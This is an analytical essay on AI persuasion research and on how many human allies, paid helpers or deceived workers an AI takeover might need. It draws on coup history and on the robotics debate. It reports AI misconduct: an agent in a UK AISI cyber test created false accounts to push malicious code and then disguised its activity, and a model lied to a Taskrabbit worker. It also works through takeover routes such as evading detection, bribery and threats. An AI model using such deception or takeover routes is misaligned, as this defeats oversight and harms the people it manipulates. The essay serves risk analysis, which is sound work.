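The best evidence on how AI compares with skilled human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026). This is the November revision of their paper on human experts, under a new title. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The volunteers didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

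To find people who could win, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 online workers and kept the best. They also recruited debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
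|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI beat every group. The researchers also estimated a separate effect for each persuader, and nobody's was higher than the AI's.

The researchers then invited the debaters back for coaching, and 43 came. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any moment in an old conversation and see what the AI would have written. Afterwards they used 54% more checkable facts per conversation, but they moved people only about 1 point further than before, which could easily be chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

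The gap closed when the researchers made the AI reply about as slowly and briefly as the coached debaters. The AI normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Copies of the AI that had to wait about 92 seconds and write about 55 words tied with the debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of under 2 points either way.

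The AI probably wins by making more claims. The slowed AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive. Accuracy didn't matter much. Volunteers who had heard many false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

This result could support either lower or higher estimates of takeover risk. A system with deep insight into human psychology should have kept an advantage even in short, slow messages, but the experiment found no sign of one. Much of the AI's lead might therefore disappear in spoken conversation, where nobody can say 294 words in a second, although speech differs from text in other ways too. However, the slowed AI was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, and a company can run as many copies of it as it can afford.

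The setup may also have held people back. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could normally do.

### Petitions and pennies

Changing a rating commits a volunteer to nothing. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked people in the UK to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, with their name and email address. A short conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

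Chatbots that changed opinions more didn't tend to get more signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, the instruction to use information was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Opinions shifted mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

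If that pattern holds more widely, an AI system that needs human helpers would do better to look for people who already agree with it than to convert opponents. Scores for changing opinions, which most studies report, would then be a poor guide to how many helpers a system could get.

Hackenburg, Wagner and their team also tested charitable giving. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each volunteer received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to that charity after a conversation with a canvasser or an AI. The canvassers increased the average donation by about 7p compared with a control group, and the AI increased it by about 21p.

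The AI was about three times as effective, but the difference was only 15p, from money the volunteers had just been given. Linch thinks the paper substantially overstates this result, because decisions about fractions of a pound may not generalise to ordinary donations. The result is still informative because the AI beat its opponents at raising money for a charity they knew. But we can't infer from it whether anyone would hand over £500, let alone access to a computer network.

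### How quickly the effects fade

In the study of 707 issues, 36% to 42% of the change in people's opinions remained a month later. In the study of experts, the researchers asked 2,782 of the volunteers for their opinions again in September 2026, most of them about ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. When volunteers in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they gave.

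Volunteers' politeness to researchers is unlikely to explain an effect that lasts for months, so the AI probably did change some minds. But the effect fades, so a campaign that wants votes in November can't rely on a conversation in January. Fading would be less of a problem for an AI system that needed someone to do one thing, such as approve a request, because the person could do it before the conversation ended.

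### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues, whose advertisement on Meta's platforms led fewer than 1% of the people who saw it into a conversation, also worked out what each changed vote would cost:

*cost per vote = cost of one conversation ÷ share of people whose vote it changes*

The cost estimates assume that a conversation has a lasting effect on 5% of people. Recruiting unpaid volunteers through Meta cost $3.68 per conversation, mostly for advertising, or $74 per vote. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $53 per vote. Hiring them through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, cost $48 per vote, but Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 votes.

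The researchers' estimate that ordinary video advertising costs $100 per vote makes the chatbot look cheap, but it assumes that advertisements keep only 1% of their experimental effect. On that assumption, one viewer in 2,000 changes their vote, and each view costs 5 cents. With the experts' median guess of 14%, one viewer in about 143 does, and the cost falls to about $7 per vote, around a seventh of the cost of the cheapest chatbot.

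These estimates are too uncertain to show which method is cheaper.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns had good reason to try AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to Tadepalli, they spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements and acknowledged that the ads hadn't been very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost badly.

A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters, which is the closest real equivalent of the experiments. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied. Of those, between 10% and 20% kept talking for an hour or more, much longer than any of the experimental conversations. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million people would get about 17,000 replies and perhaps 2,000 or 3,000 long conversations. Even if the chatbot changed the votes of 5% of those who replied, the campaign would gain only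 850 votes.

People who get a campaign text also know that it is partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that the volunteers in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, but they had agreed to talk to it anyway.

Tadepalli finds the overall result most convincing. He argues that if AI advertising worked, Republicans should have gained late support that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

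This is weak evidence, because election results have many causes. Voters may have been unhappy with the economy or the president, more Democrats may have turned out than pollsters expected, or the polls may have had an unrelated error. If AI advertisements had gained Republicans one point while everything else lost them five, the result would look the same. The polls would also already have counted anyone an advertisement persuaded in September. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to show the advertisements in randomly chosen places and not in others.

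Most of the money also went to AI-generated advertisements, which are just videos that were cheap to make. They can't answer objections or produce 37 claims about whatever the viewer cares about, so their failure is weak evidence about chatbots. The reply rate is much better evidence, though it comes from one campaign and measures only whether people would talk, not how many changed their minds.

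### Covert influence operations

Some governments and other groups secretly use AI to push their views online. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli, the first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far propaganda spreads beyond the accounts that post it. Some operators got no replies from anyone else, so they had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

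These operators were willing to lie, so research ethics can't explain their failure. But they used 2024 models, mainly to write posts, and the experiments suggest that posts are less persuasive than conversations. Also, OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, so one that befriended 50 people might never appear in a report, although an operation that changed millions of minds would probably leave some trace.

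### Forethought's judgement

Linch, writing for Forethought in October 2026, tried to put all this evidence together. The article describes four levels of persuasive ability:

- the median person
- the median professional, such as a salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating
- the best humans, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in person
- genuinely superhuman persuasion

Linch's best guess is that current AI falls between the first two. The experiments alone would put it higher, at or above the median professional. Linch thinks they may even understate what AI can do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits and publish months after the models come out. But AI persuasion seems to have had much less effect in the world than you would expect from professional-level skill. Linch gives more weight to that overall impression than to the experiments, with moderate uncertainty.

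Beating a debater in a text conversation about housing policy doesn't show that an AI can build a friendship, negotiate a treaty or start a religion.

However, the lack of visible effects may not be a good reason to rank AI below human professionals, who also often achieve very little in the field. Partly because real campaigns usually change so few minds, Chen and colleagues assumed that advertisements lose 99% of their effect. If the median political professional had run the same text-message campaign, most voters would probably have ignored it too.

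AI persuasion may have weak effects in the field because the systems lack skill or because they lack an audience. The experiments support the second explanation, at least for short conversations about policy. Lacking an audience would matter much less with officials who already consult an AI system. But an audience may not be enough, since a chatbot that people were already using barely changed their views in Kalla's eight-week study.

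### What no study has measured

The experiments did not test the kind of help that a takeover might need. Researchers asked participants for nothing more demanding than signatures and small donations, which they describe as low-cost or low-stakes. Someone helping a misaligned AI system might have to break a rule, risk a job or lie to a colleague. Some people have done drastic things after long conversations with chatbots, but nobody knows how often this happens or whether an AI could cause it on purpose.

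Nearly all the experiments also measure one conversation between strangers. Kalla's experiment is an exception, but its chatbot argued about only one subject. Nobody has tested what happens when a person relies on the same AI system every day for a year and it is usually right. The effect of each conversation might fade before the next one, as the follow-ups suggest, or trust might build up until the person accepts what the system says with little argument.

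The experiments in which AI beat experts used paid online volunteers, and none selected participants for their authority. The closest evidence on how officials might respond is that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among volunteers who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. That drop is small, but a defence minister also has classified briefings, a staff and a reputation to protect, though she may have far less time to check what she reads.

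## How many human allies a takeover needs

Whether the effects in these experiments matter for takeover depends heavily on how many people a takeover would need. An AI system that wins over one person in a thousand would be very ineffective in an election campaign. But if it needed any five helpers and approached 10,000 people, it would have about a 97% chance of getting them, assuming each person decides independently. If it needed five million helpers, it would have to approach five billion people, more than half of humanity.

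Persuasive skill still matters when a takeover needs only a few human allies, because people who refuse can report what happened. Suppose each approach has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the plan. A system that wins over one person in a thousand needs about 5,000 approaches to get five helpers, and the chance that no approach exposes the plan is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%. A system that wins over one person in ten needs only about 50 approaches, and its plan stays hidden about 95% of the time.

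It also matters whether any five people will do. If the system needs five particular people, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 1 in 100,000.

### Knowing and unknowing help

A knowing ally understands that an AI system is trying to gain power and helps it anyway, while an unknowing helper doesn't realise this. For example, a landlord might rent a warehouse to what looks like an ordinary company, and the engineers at a power station help every AI system that runs on its electricity. In most scenarios, most people help a takeover only by not resisting it.

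Unknowing helpers are much easier to get than knowing ones. They don't have to want AI to rule the world, and many of them are just doing their jobs. They also can't expose much, because they don't know there is a plot. But if the truth came out, millions of them might stop helping on the same day, whereas people who had known all along would have no new reason to stop. A takeover that relies on unknowing help therefore has to be finished, or at least very hard to interrupt, by the time people work out what is happening.

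### Outnumbering people with copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity even if they were no cleverer than people, because there could be so many of them. He asks readers to assume that the systems have decided to work together against humans and considers only whether they would win.

His number comes from how much more computation it takes to train a system than to run it. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second.

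*10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years*

The computing power that produced the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one, until there were billions.

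The result changes in proportion to both assumptions. If each copy took ten times as much computing power to run, there would be 30 million copies. Forethought's report on coups gives a higher figure of 1 to 10 billion copies by 2030, if AI systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain. Each could work about five times as many hours as a person. For comparison, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate that about 200,000 copies of GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025. Their estimate appears in *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They doubt that one copy will ever be much like one person.

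One critic of Karnofsky's argument doubted that hundreds of millions of AI copies would be useful so quickly. Somebody has to organise them, and many inventions need factories, trials and regulatory approval before they earn any money. The critic still found a takeover plausible, because it might not need that many copies.

Even 300 million copies run on computers that people can unplug. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AI systems would need an "AI headquarters", a place where they could run servers and build equipment safely. Human allies could own or rent the property, so the authorities would see only an ordinary business. He thinks AI systems could recruit allies by manipulation, deception or threats, or by sincerely promising to treat them better after the takeover. He doesn't estimate how many allies the systems would need, but he thinks "a few human allies" could be enough for one system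 to get started in a world with very few AI systems. He notes that a system could also rent servers by posing as a customer.

Many more people would help without knowing it. Karnofsky expects humans to do most of the work of making AI systems numerous and powerful, because it's profitable. By the time AI systems operate factories, vehicles and perhaps military drones, millions of people may have helped deploy them without wanting AI to take over.

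The critic suggested another way for AI systems to get a headquarters. Governments competing over AI might build research sites with their own power supplies and protection against missiles, and staff them with isolated people who put their country's interests far above humanity's. These people would knowingly give AI systems a safe place to work because they feared a rival country, so no AI system would have to persuade them. They would think they were protecting a national project, without knowing they were helping a takeover.

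This possibility weakens the case that persuasion is necessary, but the AI systems would still depend on people, because the staff could cut off the power if they found out what was happening.

### The number at each stage

The accounts of takeover disagree less about the number of allies if we count separately for each stage. Roughly, they assume the following.

| Stage | Knowing allies | Other people it depends on |
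|---|---|---|
| Gaining a first foothold | None, or a few | Developers and customers who put the system to use |
| Keeping access to computers and power | A few, to hold property and sign contracts | Millions who keep the power grid, networks and chip factories running |
| Holding off a response | Thousands if people do the fighting, perhaps none if machines do | Most soldiers, officials and citizens, who must not resist |
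| Running an economy without people | None, once machines can do all the work | Tens of millions of workers until then |

The second stage could last a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI system could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. It could run on our computers, take control of our industrial machines and use existing robots to build better robot factories, until it no longer needed us. They point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, and they think this would be much easier for a superintelligent system because it would start with our factories.

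This is a good argument that an AI system wouldn't have to build its own economy before it became dangerous. But using human infrastructure also means relying on the people who maintain it. If a system needed only a few months to replace them, it might finish before they understood what they were helping. If it needed 20 years, it would have to keep the secret that long or find some other way to keep people working.

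At the third stage, Karnofsky imagines a headquarters with enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. People might see that the AI systems inside wanted independence and had behaved badly, without knowing how dangerous they were. He also mentions that AI systems could make a deal with a government. If a few leaders agreed, an entire army might protect the AI systems, though the soldiers would still have to obey.

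Steckler, the former company commander, would put the numbers at this stage higher because most American military equipment needs people to operate it. Historical coups give some idea of how many of those people would have to take part.

### How many people a coup takes

In October 1960 the South Korean general Park Chung Hee had nine core plotters in an army of about 600,000. Over the following months their plans became an open secret. Park told the army's chief of staff, Chang Do-yong, about the plot and offered him the leadership. Chang turned it down but didn't warn the government or arrest anyone. When a report of the plot reached the prime minister, Chang convinced him it was unreliable.

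On the night of the May 1961 coup, military police came to arrest the plotters, and Park won them over with a speech. His side then announced the coup on the radio in Chang's name, without Chang's approval. The president accepted the takeover, and soon twenty divisions in Seoul supported the new rulers.

Park needed some people to fight for him, but he needed many more to know about the plot and do nothing. His most valuable helper was arguably Chang, who never agreed beforehand to join.

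Larger groups have failed. More than 1,000 Japanese soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo in February 1936, but their coup collapsed within days. After Turkey's failed coup of July 2016, the military counted 8,651 participants, or 1.5% of its personnel, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Military says 8,651 soldiers participated in Turkey’s coup attempt*. They had 74 tanks and 24 fighter jets. A group of 38 officers led Turkey's successful coup of 1960.

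These figures count different things, because the 38 officers had soldiers under them, but they are some evidence that the number of participants doesn't determine the result. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions (units of several hundred soldiers each) when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) models a coup as a problem of coordination within the elite, in which influence comes from weapons, command and closeness to the centre of power. In this model, adding people doesn't help by itself.

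Capozza puts the success rate of coups near one-half, but that rate counts only plotters who act. In the model, they act only when their prospects justify the risk of being hanged, so the rate doesn't mean that a group of nine plotters has an even chance.

Rank seems to matter much more than numbers. The political scientist Holger Albrecht and colleagues found that coup attempts by top officers are far more likely to succeed than those by middle and lower ranks. Naunihal Singh, whose theory of coups Davidson cited, reached a similar conclusion from his database of coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh's reasoning, as Orbach (2017) explains in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, is that senior generals have the connections to control what other officers hear, so they can make everyone believe that the coup has already won. This suggests that winning over one general could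 help an AI system, which has no rank of its own, more than winning over thousands of privates.

### Would people stay passive?

Singh's research also suggests that plotters don't need the public on their side. He found that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding, and that officers' own politics have little effect on which side they join. A reviewer of his book had called a coup in Lesotho unlikely because most people there opposed military rule, and admitted the mistake in Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

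But others have found that civilians matter more. The Baker Institute's *Civilian Support for Military Coups Isn’t a Bug — It’s a Feature* describes civilian support for coups as common and often critical, and gives recent examples from Mali, Burkina Faso and Guinea. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (2017), from the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, counts dozens of times in recent decades that civil society rose against a coup. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters seized a television station and announced their victory, much as Singh would advise. President Erdoğan then addressed the country through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the coup failed.

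Orbach adds that seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, so Singh's conclusions may not apply everywhere. In Japan in 1936, the senior army leadership seemed divided until the emperor ordered them to crush the revolt. Most officers regarded his orders as divine, so no one with influence could support the rebels any longer. Democracies may have a similar defence. Forethought points out that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

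People who would accept an unfamiliar general as ruler might not accept an AI system. A general staging a coup can expect many officers not to care much who wins, but most would probably care a great deal if the choice were between humans and an AI system. The system could avoid this problem by ruling through a human whom everyone believed to be in charge. It would then need one very important ally and the same passive consent as an ordinary coup.

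An AI system that controlled communications might also create the appearance of consent. In 1991, the leaders of a coup in the Soviet Union had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side persuaded everyone that soldiers were deserting the coup. Its leaders became almost certain that their troops would disobey, and called off their attack on the parliament. Yeltsin's supporters had changed only what people believed about each other, not anyone's political views, so a poll of attitudes to the coup would have missed the change.

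### What robots change

Forethought argues that AI could remove the need for human supporters altogether. Loyal military robots could replace human battalions, and AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience useless. Once in power, a ruler could replace even the people who had helped him. An AI system that ruled for itself would likewise no longer need anyone's consent.

How soon this could happen depends on machines that can do physical work. Forethought quotes an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, a figure that might fall below $1 with mass production. To replace workers, the robots would also have to be able to do their jobs.

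In January 2026, Cotra proposed a way to track this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She asks when AI will be self-sufficient, meaning that if every human died, AI systems could keep their power stations, mines and chip factories running and keep multiplying. She later debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people, and she thinks that number will more likely than not reach zero within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years.

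Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra thinks the main problem is the software that controls them. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful fairly quickly, and companies already make thousands or tens of thousands a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled every year, it would reach about 10 million a year after ten years. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Robot hands are much worse than human ones, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow can't replace a person who can work for 30 years. He reported on delivery robots that seemed about to become common everywhere, but six years later they still hadn't.

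Cotra also asks about a halfway point where unskilled people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI system tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything, if people were willing, which he hopes they wouldn't be. It would greatly reduce the number of experts an AI system needed, but not necessarily the number of people. When Cotra asks whether a few thousand humans could be enough alongside millions of robots, Lee says no, because the remaining work is spread all over the world. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, for example, somebody has to be there when a machine breaks.

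Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 million people do the necessary work and machines take over 99% of it. The remaining hours would keep 400,000 people busy. But if the work were spread across two million sites that each needed one person on call, it would still require at least two million people.

Some of those people would also be hard to replace. Lee suspects that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because the workers know things about their machines that aren't in any textbook. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a clever enough system could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks a superintelligent system might skip humanoid robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, much as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. The number of humans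 needed would then fall very suddenly, but Lee thinks the technology could take decades to develop.

Better robots could make persuasion more useful for some years by reducing the number of human allies a takeover needs. If 40 million people have to help, that is about one person in 200 worldwide. If 1,000 are enough, it is one in eight million, and as Cotra points out, a few willing defectors or people acting under threat could then make a takeover possible. An AI system that could win over only the most easily influenced people would have no chance in the first case but might have a good one in the second. Once machines can do everything, the number falls to zero and persuasion adds nothing at this stage.

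### Needing people after winning

AI's need for human workers after a takeover is a strong objection to scenarios in which it kills everyone early on. Cotra treats AI self-sufficiency as a requirement for human extinction. A forecaster who expects robots to improve slowly therefore has good reason to place extinction well after takeover, or to think it much less likely.

The need for human workers is a weaker objection to takeover itself. People might keep the power stations running because their own families need electricity, whoever is in charge. A general strike would quickly hurt the strikers, and each worker might hope that others would take the risk.

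Dictators rely on police and soldiers to make resistance dangerous, and these people have to choose their side knowingly. Until robots can do that job, an AI system ruling openly would need enough loyal humans to control everyone else, probably many thousands in a large country. It could reduce the number by watching people through their phones and cameras, but it would still need humans to make arrests.

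## Paying, hiring, deceiving or threatening people instead of persuading them

An AI system that needs people to make arrests, move goods or approve requests could pay, deceive or threaten them instead of persuading them. The more of these it can do, the less being bad at persuasion would limit it.

If an AI system can persuade someone to do a $10,000 job for free, it saves $10,000. That could determine whether a system with no money gets the job done, but it would hardly matter to an equally persuasive system with $100 million.

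These methods make persuasion less important only if they work on the people an AI would otherwise have to persuade. A rich system can hire drivers, but it may not be able to bribe a general who already has money and would risk execution for treason.

The published accounts mention four main ways to get help. Roughly, they compare like this.

| Route | What it needs most | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
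| Paying for ordinary work without revealing its purpose | Money and secrecy | Workers refuse odd jobs, ask questions or leave for better pay |
| Deceiving people about who is asking | Secrecy and information about the person | The person checks, refuses and perhaps warns others |
| Threatening people | Something they are afraid of, and secrecy | The target reports the threat, or gives in and later turns on the system |
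| Sincerely converting people | Time | Most people say no, some report it, and converts change their minds |

### Wages for ordinary work

AI systems can already hire people openly. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. By March it connected hundreds of thousands of people with AI agents, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026). But *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that its writer looked for work there soon after the launch and earned nothing. A long list of willing workers is some evidence that people don't mind having an AI boss, but not that AI agents are getting much done through them.

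JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) points out that nobody wrote contract or labour law for AI systems that hire people, because no legal system recognises an AI as a person. It also cites the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, who warned some forty years ago that a company could one day lose all its humans without anyone noticing, since its products and paperwork would look the same. Someone working for such a company would have no obvious reason to be suspicious, but they would also have no loyalty to it and might leave as soon as another employer offered more.

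Wages are affordable for a small plan but not for a large one. At $30 an hour, 50 people working full-time for a year cost about $3 million. Cotra thinks today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of workers, and paying 40 million people at the same rate would cost $2.4 trillion a year. An AI system wouldn't have to find that money itself, because these workers already have employers who pay them, but it would need those employers to carry on as usual.

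A system has to get money before it can pay or hire anyone. Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that how much it could get depends on its starting position, its abilities and the competition it faces. In one of his examples, a laboratory notices its AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. Persuasion would be most useful to a system at this early stage, when it has no money and people are watching it closely.

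### Deception about who is asking

In 2023, a Taskrabbit worker solved a CAPTCHA for an AI system that falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. According to 80,000 Hours, he received a five-star review and a 10% tip. He was doing the job for money, and the lie mattered only because he asked whether his customer was a robot, which many workers wouldn't do.

A much more serious case came in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI models could hack into a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving the internet connected and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. In the worst case in AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false accounts to press the project's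 maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

That model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it believe that no permitted solution existed, but it sometimes behaved the same way when it had everything it needed.

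The agent may have thought it was still inside a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations of the test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies. This is fairly good evidence that current models will sometimes deceive strangers to finish a task.

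It's much weaker evidence about how well deception works. If false accounts worked on one maintainer in ten, a single attempt would fail 90% of the time, but a system that tried 20 unrelated projects would have about an 88% chance of fooling at least one. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Repeated attempts also give an agent more chances to be caught, though. AISI discovered the incident when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a testing system, and it stopped every run within an hour of the alert, so an agent that needed 20 attempts might not get them. In an article on how AI could take power, 80,000 Hours argues that better monitoring makes it harder for AI systems to manipulate people. It adds that a system good at deceiving people would also find hacking, making money and its other routes to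 power easier, so deception can strengthen the other alternatives to persuasion as well as being one itself.

### Threats and bribes

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists blackmail material and money among the things a rogue AI could use to influence people. A threat can work quickly and takes few resources if the target gives in. But the target then has a strong reason to want the AI gone and knows enough to report it. This fits Agent-5's caution about blackmail in *AI 2027*.

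Blackmail might also be easier to train out of a system than other ways of getting help. Carlsmith suggests that developers could succeed in removing a system's most harmful tendencies, such as directly harming people, even if it still sought power in other ways. Such a system might refuse to threaten people but still be willing to hire or persuade them. Persuasion would then matter more, because threats would no longer be an alternative.

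After a small experiment in June 2025 on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, one reader concluded that bribery and blackmail are the most effective kinds of persuasion, because they can get people to do what you want without convincing them that it is good. Yudkowsky had suggested testing superhuman persuasion with a bet that someone would have to settle as "no" unless an AI talked them into "yes". The writer of Manifold's newsletter tried this with humans doing the persuading and promised to try very hard to settle on "no".

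A couple of hundred people bet on what the writer would decide, and many of them started lobbying. Some threatened the writer with bad ratings, and the writer publicly refused to negotiate. Cat pictures and offers of play money had little effect. One man sent long messages every day, written with the help of AI, and eventually met the writer in person. He had a side bet with his son on the result, which the writer found one of the most persuasive things about his case. On the last day, several people pledged large donations to charity. The writer chose "yes", after starting out about 80% confident of choosing "no". People gave about $4,000 to charity, though the writer thought about half of that might have been given anyway.

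The reader's conclusion goes further than this. The writer did say that positive and negative methods had turned out equally persuasive, but also that bribery worked far better when combined with other forms of persuasion, so it's hard to say how much of the result came from the money and how much from a likeable stranger with a family story. Each side's efforts also provoked more from the other, since people who had bet on "no" could plead and offer bribes too.

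The experiment involved one person, who lost nothing by giving in and felt that refusing to listen to anybody would have made it pointless. Another reader pointed out that someone who had held out would now be drawing the opposite lesson. The experiment shows that a person who sincerely intends to say no can change their mind within a month in return for a few thousand dollars in charitable donations and some attention. We can't tell from it what it would cost to get somebody to betray an employer or a country, or whether any price would be enough.

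The writer also didn't know whether to count a bribe as AI persuasion if a human had given the AI the money. Comparing costs is one way to settle this. A reader argued that bribery doesn't scale because money runs out, and guessed that less than $100 of computing should be enough to persuade a substantial fraction of people. The reader gave no evidence for that figure, but if it's right, persuasion would be cheaper than bribery whenever a system needed many helpers.

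### Sincere conversion

Converting people takes little money, and converts might do things that nobody would do for pay. *AI Deception* (2023) suggests that AI systems could win people's devotion by acting as their girlfriends and boyfriends or by leading religions, and mentions that AI systems have already given sermons.

Converting people takes time, and a system that a newer model may replace within months can't wait for a religion to grow. Conversion also means telling people something close to the truth, so anyone who says no could report what they were told.

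Promising people a future reward is partly payment and partly persuasion. A system with no money could offer people wealth, power or health after it had won, and Karnofsky thinks some systems might sincerely promise to treat their allies better. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online companion to their book, that it would be a mistake to count on this. They say humans sometimes keep promises because of emotions such as honour, which we shouldn't expect a very alien mind to have. If people believe this argument, promises will be worth little as payment, and a system with nothing else to offer would first have to persuade people that it was trustworthy.

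Payment replaces persuasion more completely when the person gets the money now than when the reward depends on a takeover that hasn't happened.

### Deals that both sides want

This section has so far treated paying people and persuading them as different things. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) argues that most persuasion works by finding something that really is in the other person's interest, so the persuader can show them true evidence that they would benefit and doesn't have to trick or charm them.

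He compares a good persuader to a market maker, a trader who offers to buy shares from anyone selling and sell them to anyone buying. The market maker produces nothing tangible, but saves people the trouble of finding each other and takes a small cut. A persuader who knows what many people want can similarly arrange deals among them. Two people may have few useful deals to make with each other, but a hundred people have many more, and whoever arranges them becomes hard to do without.

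Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the job was thought to be a curse. The two previous leaders had lost their seats, and the leader had almost no formal power. Committee seats went largely by seniority, so many senators had ones they didn't especially want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades and persuaded senators to swap. The swaps left the senators better off, and they knew they had Johnson to thank and reason not to annoy him. He also traded votes, campaign money and help with local projects. Many senators disliked or distrusted him, but he became immensely powerful anyway.

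Binder thinks an AI system could do this on a much larger scale, since it could keep track of what huge numbers of people want and search through far more possible deals. He calls honest persuasion of this kind a lower bound on how persuasive AI could be, because a system that also lied would be more persuasive, and he expects even the honest kind to be well above human ability.

Being able to spot manipulation may not protect people from an AI system that pays them, because there may be no manipulation to spot. Each person can also be right to accept the payment. Suppose an AI system offers you a deal worth $1,000, and accepting adds one in a million to the chance of a takeover that you would pay $10 million to avoid. The added risk costs you only $10, so you accept. If 100,000 people do the same, the chance of a takeover rises by about 10 percentage points, which costs each of you $1 million.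 Refusing wouldn't have helped you much, because the other 99,999 would still have accepted.

The example assumes that each deal adds the same amount of risk and that people know about it. In practice, most people probably wouldn't know that their deal added any risk, so they would accept even more readily.

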